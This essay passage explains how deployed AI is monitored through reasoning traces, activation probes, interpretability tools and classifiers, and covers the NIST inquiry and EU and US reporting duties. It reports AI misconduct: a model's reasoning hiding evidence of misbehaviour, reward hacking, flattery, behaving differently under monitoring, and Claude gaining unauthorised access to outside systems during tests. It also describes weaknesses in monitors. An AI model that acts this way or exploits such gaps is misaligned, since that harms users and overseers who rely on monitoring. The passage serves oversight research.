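These proxies are imperfect, because a model that could solve a problem silently may still write out every step. Across the 12 models in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, the relationship between controlling the reasoning and how much it revealed depended on which tests the researchers compared. The evidence for Astra is more direct. In its report on the model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The Stack reported that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said AISI also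 found the reasoning more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret. OpenAI told Axios, for *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), that it had not deliberately made Astra write less.

Organisations that deploy a model may see even less. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in May 2026 that OpenAI gave customers summaries instead of the raw reasoning, and that some of Anthropic's models omitted it by default. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

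A fall in the number of alarming passages may therefore mean that the model is behaving better or that its reasoning has become less informative, as in Google's run. To tell which, a developer has to repeat tests with planted influences on every new version. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes publishing a separate indicator for each of five conditions that must all hold for this kind of monitoring to work. If each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 77% of the time.

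### How a probe reads activations

As a language model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that takes these activations, rather than the text, as its input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains how Google DeepMind used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

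Engineers start with prompts that people or other programs have labelled harmful or harmless. They run each prompt through the model and record the activations from a layer near the middle. In the simplest design, they average each activation over the prompt and fit a weight to each average so that harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. The formula has the same form as version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, with average activations in place of facts about a patient.

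Suppose a model had only three activations, with values of 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, and the engineers had fitted weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5 and a constant of −1. The sum would be 0.5 − 0.6 + 3.0 − 1 = 1.9, and the score would be 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.9) = 0.87.

The engineers then choose a threshold using labelled prompts that the probe was not fitted on. Google's team gave most weight to avoiding false alarms on ordinary requests. With a threshold of 0.8, the prompt in the example would set off an alarm. The model already computes its activations when it handles live traffic, so the probe adds very little work. Kramár and colleagues estimate that the probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to have a language model check each request.

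A probe is much harder to interpret than Epic's formula because its inputs are unnamed activations rather than measurements such as a patient's pulse. A high score shows that the model's activity resembles its activity on the harmful examples, but not what the user or the model intends. Requests from people defending a network can look very similar to requests from attackers, so the probe's accuracy is limited by how well the labels separate them.

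Probes are also vulnerable to distribution shift. Those trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because a few alarming words hardly affect an average over thousands. Kramár and colleagues improved the results by using the highest-scoring token or ten-token window instead of the average. They did not fully solve the problem for multi-turn conversations or for users who try to defeat safeguards. Google nevertheless uses probes based on this work in Gemini.

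Anthropic's results give a better idea of error rates in live use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate language models that screen conversations with Claude for dangerous content. On 5,000 randomly chosen real conversations, these classifiers raised the share that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that combines such models with probes, which Anthropic reported refused 0.05% of live traffic. On a service with a million conversations a day, these rates would mean 3,800 daily refusals from the first system and 500 from the second.

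Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the false alarm rate could be even lower. But the refusal rate doesn't measure how many dangerous requests got through. Anthropic tests for that by paying people to attack the system, though their attempts may differ from those of real attackers.

### What interpretability methods recover

Engineers choose in advance what a probe tests for. Interpretability researchers try to find out what else a model represents and how it reaches an answer. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers label an entry, or "feature", by looking at the passages that activate it most.

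Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code and sycophantic praise, and turning up the praise feature made the model flatter people. A developer could in principle monitor this feature in live use to detect an increase in flattery without waiting for complaints. But the dictionary of features was incomplete. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. If the dictionary lacks a feature for some kind of misbehaviour, the absence of a warning is no evidence that the model isn't misbehaving in that way.

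Another method traces how features influence each other as a model produces an answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which did not match what they had traced. However, the tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it did not explain why the model paid attention to some words and not others. Analysing even a short prompt took a person hours, which is far too slow for monitoring live traffic.

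More interpretable monitors have not always been more accurate. Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that probes built on dictionary features were worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a monitor whose alarms are easier to explain and one that detects more harmful prompts.

### Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

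Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare enough. Suppose a service handles a million sessions, 100 of which involve serious misbehaviour. A probe that detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

| | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
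| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are real, a positive predictive value of 0.9%. If each flag took ten minutes to check, one person would need nearly 1,700 hours to check them all. For half of the flags to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 11,000 harmless sessions. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 33,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

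A stricter threshold reduces false flags but misses more bad sessions. A second review often works better. Suppose a language model reads every flagged session and keeps 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 bad sessions and 100 harmless ones, so 45% of the remaining flags are real. A person could check them all in about 30 hours.

| Procedure | Bad sessions caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
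|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Stricter probe: 70% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Probe, then a reviewer that wrongly keeps 1% | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Probe, then a reviewer that wrongly keeps 20% | 81 | 2,000 | 3.9% |

The last row shows what can happen if the two stages make similar mistakes. A reviewer might wrongly flag only 1% of ordinary sessions but 20% of those the probe had already wrongly flagged, such as a security specialist's legitimate work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that the errors of a probe and a separate language model are more independent than those of two separate language models. This is a good reason to combine different kinds of monitor, even if one is less accurate.

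Google's version uses two thresholds. The probe clears requests with low scores and flags those with high scores, and a language model classifies those in between. Sending 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

False alarms add up over a long session, and a single one can interrupt an hour of legitimate work. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) therefore sets its thresholds by the false alarm rate for whole sessions.

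None of these procedures shows how many bad sessions the monitor missed. In the first table, there are ten among the 989,911 unflagged sessions, so a random audit of 1,000 unflagged sessions would have about a 1% chance of including any of them. Reviewers would have to read about 66,000 for an even chance of finding one. This makes random audits almost useless here, although they work well for a medical image model.

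A developer can test a monitor by planting sessions known to be bad. If the monitor catches 270 of 300, its detection rate on them is 90%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But the monitor may do worse on misbehaviour that nobody thought to imitate.

### How far to rely on these signals

The argument for using these signals is strongest when a model has no track record, since London's case for trusting a model based on its record assumes that someone can check the outcomes. Written reasoning and activations are available immediately, before anyone knows whether the work was right and sometimes before the model has acted. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI found that reading a model's reasoning could catch far more reward hacking than watching its actions and outputs, and that GPT-4o could monitor the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model. AISI's May 2026 study *Will it become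 harder to oversee AI systems?*, which included interviews with 25 experts, concludes that existing methods largely work well on today's systems.

The same study also gives reasons not to depend on them. It identifies more than 20 ways oversight could degrade, and some losses could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track the properties involved. Newer methods are not yet mature enough to compensate. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

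A more basic limitation is that even faithful written reasoning may not reveal a mistake. The reasoning can show that a model is cheating or ignoring an instruction, as OpenAI's long-running model did, but a mistaken model may accurately describe how it reached a wrong answer. If it misjudges a patient's symptoms for plausible reasons, its reasoning and a probe for deception may both show nothing unusual, so someone who knows the right diagnosis still has to check the answer.

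Monitors also need their own ground truth. Engineers need labelled examples to build a probe, and they need cases where they know what influenced the model's answer to test a reasoning monitor. They can produce both in advance for a known problem, which helps when outcomes from live use are slow or missing. They have no examples for a problem nobody has thought of, such as flattery when GPT-4o was tested for release.

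An alarm from these methods is therefore a good reason to investigate a session, but a lack of alarms is weak evidence that a model is working well. Experts in AISI's study disagreed about whether monitoring only a model's actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones could prevent enough harm if written reasoning stopped being useful. A developer that expects to need such safeguards would do better to test them while it can still compare their alarms with the model's reasoning.

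Developers may also be able to make reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning they or other researchers had made less informative, for instance by compressing it or training the model against a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. But reasoning can help predict an answer without revealing what caused it, so a developer using this method would still need to plant hints and check whether the reasoning mentions them.

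## Who can see what: the NIST inquiry and the duty to monitor

The company that runs a model can probe its activations and read its raw reasoning, but it often doesn't learn whether the model's work turned out well. A hospital or business that uses the model may find out, but it usually can't examine the model. Deployed models are therefore hard to assess partly because different organisations hold different parts of the evidence.

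In their March 2026 report for NIST, Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the one team without them failed. One failure is weak evidence, but every team studied the same model, so its complexity doesn't explain the difference in their results.

### What practitioners told NIST

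NIST held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues also reviewed the research literature, starting with 23 papers and following citations and attendees' suggestions until they had 87. They sorted the material into six kinds of monitoring.

| Kind of monitoring | Question | A difficulty that attendees or researchers described |
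|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Some measures require tracking over a long period |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Costs such as staff time are hard to track |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | People ignore pop-up surveys, or only unhappy users answer |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it is being monitored |
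| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Many organisations don't check for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? | A harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

These are practitioners' views, including the entry on terms of service, and the inquiry did not measure how common each difficulty is or how well any monitoring method works. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's own summary, describes the main contribution as documenting the challenges and reporting experts' views. Attendees talked relatively more about human factors than the papers did, and less about security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected how people interact with deployed systems.

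Many comments concerned information that does not reach the people who need it. A developer may not know how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors this and passes the information back. Deployers complained that they could not see what outside suppliers did with their data. Some don't know which AI systems their staff use, because employees put work questions to chatbots through personal accounts. Attendees were also unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria. Incident monitoring also depends heavily on news coverage, according to one attendee, and a gradual loss of accuracy is unlikely to make the news.

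Even when organisations share their figures, these may not be comparable, because the right measure depends on the use. A system that handles only some inputs well can be valuable in one setting and useless in another. One attendee said that teams calculated their metrics so differently that it was hard to build a common monitoring tool. Similarly, the share of alerts from Epic's sepsis model that were correct depended on which definition of sepsis a hospital used.

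Privacy also limits what organisations can share. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and its contracts with business customers may forbid sharing too. Removing names is not always enough, because the times and details of someone's activity can reveal who they are. In 2025, privacy rules also restricted which conversations Anthropic's own engineers could read.

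Attendees also saw little incentive to report incidents, and said that some companies benefit from keeping socially useful information to themselves. They mentioned two ways monitoring can go wrong even when a company wants it to work. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it, which is roughly what happened when OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings. The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where data is easy to get instead of where the problem is likely to be.

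### Which party holds which evidence

The table shows what each party typically has. An outside evaluator is an organisation, such as a university team or METR, that neither built the system nor uses it for its own work.

| Evidence | Developer | Deployer | User | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model internals | Yes | Only if the developer publishes or shares them | Same as the deployer | Same, or by special agreement |
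| Conversations and other outputs | Many, within privacy limits | Those from its own service | Their own | Public collections, or what a company shares |
| Outcomes | Seldom | Sometimes, often late | Their own | Only if a deployer or user shares them |
| Incident reports | Those that customers send, and its own | Those from its staff and customers | Their own complaints | Published ones, or what a company shares |

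No column is complete, so some shortfalls are beyond what any one party can establish.

| Shortfall | What the developer lacks | What the deployer or user lacks |
|---|---|---|
| An update makes a model worse for one hospital's patients | The patients' outcomes | Details of what changed, and when |
| An update causes a few extra errors at each of many hospitals | Outcomes from all the hospitals | Enough cases to notice |
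| A chatbot's flattery leads people into bad decisions | What people did after the conversation | Other people's conversations |

The second of these can stay hidden even if every hospital keeps careful records. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same image model, and each normally discovers 10 cancers a year that the model missed. An update raises this to 12. Chance alone moves a hospital's count by about three, so no single hospital would have reason to complain. Across all 100 hospitals, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,200, while chance variation is about 32. Anyone who added up the counts would see the problem, but the developer doesn't have them and the hospitals have no reason to compare theirs.

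Pooling shows that performance has fallen but not why. To find the cause, somebody has to match the outcomes with the developer's record of changes. The user who audited Claude Code sessions in 2026 had no such record and probably blamed the wrong change.

### What outside reviewers can see

Developers also hold most of the evidence about how well their own monitoring works. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of a report on the risks from its models. The *Risk Report* (2026) describes at length how the company monitors Claude when its own staff use it. Readers of the public version cannot tell whether the redacted parts would change their view of that monitoring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

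The reviewers' access was limited too, because they worked only from the internal report and could not compare its claims with the underlying records. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of their conclusions changed while the company was checking the text. Anthropic shared extensive further data for a later review of a different section, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it, so readers can know when a conclusion rests on evidence they cannot check.

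An outside review can also help a developer find evidence it already holds. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that were meant to be offline. Staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering transcripts for METR in August, the company came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. These were tests, not customers' sessions, but the episode shows that a company can miss a failure recorded in its own transcripts.

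### What the EU's AI Act requires

Most of this sharing has been voluntary so far, but the European Union's AI Act makes some of it compulsory for "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in hiring, credit and education, as well as AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. The main duties fall on the provider, which is usually the developer.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers, and to follow a written monitoring plan. This duty addresses outcomes, the biggest gap in the developer's column. Article 26 supports it by requiring deployers to monitor the system and inform the provider of problems. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published the Act with the latest amendments marked.

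Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to the text in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, the general deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

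Most systems do not yet face these duties. The rules on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the core ones. These now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The postponement does not mention Articles 72 and 73, so on a literal reading they have applied since August 2026. In practice they probably bind almost nobody yet, because the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk have been postponed, as has the deployer's duty in Article 26. The amended Act also exempts systems that went on the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

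This exemption conflicts with the reasons for monitoring. A private hospital could buy a model in 2027 and use it for ten years without Article 72 ever applying, as long as the model's design stayed the same, even if the hospital's patients, scanners and treatment guidelines all changed. EU medical device law has its own surveillance rules, but they would not cover a system that ranks job applicants.

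### An incident report needs somebody to notice

The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice introducing draft guidance on Article 73, lists early detection of risks among the aims. The reporting deadline does little to achieve this, because it starts to run only when somebody becomes aware of an incident. Suppose a model begins to make dangerous errors on 1 March and a hospital notices on 1 September. The provider can meet the deadline by reporting on 16 September, even though the failure went unnoticed for 184 days. A company that never looks for failures has nothing to report, so Article 73 depends on Article 72, which requires companies to monitor their systems.

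The Commission's draft reporting form could at least show how long detection takes. The form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for when an incident happened and when somebody detected it. If authorities published the difference, researchers would have figures on delay that now come only from a few companies' own accounts. The figures would still leave out failures that nobody had detected.

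Many of the failures in earlier sections might not have been reportable anyway. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of the cases at Michigan, and some of those patients may have died. But it is hard to link a death to a missed alert when doctors are also looking for sepsis. Several weeks of worse code from Claude would seldom cause serious harm that anyone could trace. The same is true of flattery, except in extreme cases.

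Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It is also uncertain which incidents this duty covers. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

Regulators can also demand evidence directly. The July amendment puts the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of most systems, such as ChatGPT, whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. The office can order a company to provide access to a system, explain it, preserve data and admit inspectors, and it can appoint independent experts to help. These powers are the most direct remedy for outside evaluators' lack of access. National authorities, rather than the AI Office, supervise systems that one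 company builds on another's model and AI in products such as medical devices.

### Monitoring medical devices in the United States

American law already requires reports of harm from medical devices, including those that use AI. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how it should measure the performance of AI devices in use. It asked about metrics, data sources, the signs that should trigger a response, and how clinicians interact with the devices. The request created no new duty to monitor.

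A case at the University of Pennsylvania's health system shows that reports of harm can miss an AI system's failures. An algorithm there predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and prompts their doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths. According to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, it failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed, and some of those patients may have had unnecessary chemotherapy. Doctors who received no prompt had no reason to file a report, but a routine check of the algorithm's performance revealed the decline.

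The next table sets each duty against the gaps in the evidence.

| Duty or power | Evidence it moves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Article 72 | Performance data, from deployers to developers | Older systems with an unchanged design |
| Article 73 | Serious incidents, from developers to authorities | Errors that nobody has noticed or linked to serious harm |
| AI Office's powers | Access to systems and records, from developers to the regulator | Medical devices, and systems built on another company's model |
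| US device reporting | Deaths and serious injuries, from manufacturers and hospitals to the FDA | Gradual loss of accuracy, and software that is not a medical device |

Only Article 72 requires anyone to look for a decline before it has caused serious harm. It could also lead a developer to pool results from many hospitals, as in the example of the missed cancers. Users gain least from these duties. They can complain to an authority, but they still have little evidence of how a system treats other people.

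### Cost, privacy and paperwork

Hospitals and companies have reasonable objections to more monitoring. Scientific American reports that auditing two models for fairness and reliability at Stanford took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. A hospital that audited 50 models a year at that rate would need about 2,900 hours, or more than one and a half full-time employees. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, doubted that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. Attendees at the NIST workshops raised similar concerns about budgets and a shortage of qualified staff.

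A developer could reduce the cost by writing the testing software once for all its customers, leaving each hospital to supply its own outcome data. Hospitals would still need local checks, because accuracy varies so much between them, and some came to rely on Epic's first sepsis model because they skipped those checks. Article 72 also requires monitoring in proportion to the risk, so a tool that drafts appointment letters needs less than one that predicts deaths. The elapsed time at Stanford is a harder problem than the hours of work, because if an audit takes ten months, the developer may have replaced the model before the results arrive.

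The privacy objection is strongest against sharing full records, and much useful monitoring doesn't need them. To detect the extra missed cancers, the developer only needs to know how many patients the model assessed at each hospital and how many cancers it missed. Even a count can identify someone if a small hospital had a single case, so such a hospital may have to report less often or combine its figures with a neighbour's. Finding the cause of an error does require examining individual cases, but a few reviewers bound by confidentiality could do that once the counts had shown a problem.

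Paperwork can hinder the measurements it is meant to ensure. One attendee at the NIST workshops said that an organisation could take months to approve a study, even if it was exempt from the rules on human-subjects research. The European Parliament and Council accepted that the AI Act had created a heavier burden than expected. They dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template and asked the Commission to provide guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of the postponed rules takes effect. They argued that this change would let providers design monitoring to suit their own organisations.

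This flexibility is sensible when the right measure depends on the use, but it will make results harder to compare. A few common fields, such as the dates of failure and detection, would preserve some comparability with little extra work. Another attendee asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring given so many compliance failures. A company can complete either a free-form plan or a fixed template and still measure the wrong thing, so neither format would settle the question. A regulator would learn more by asking how many deliberately planted faults the monitoring had caught.
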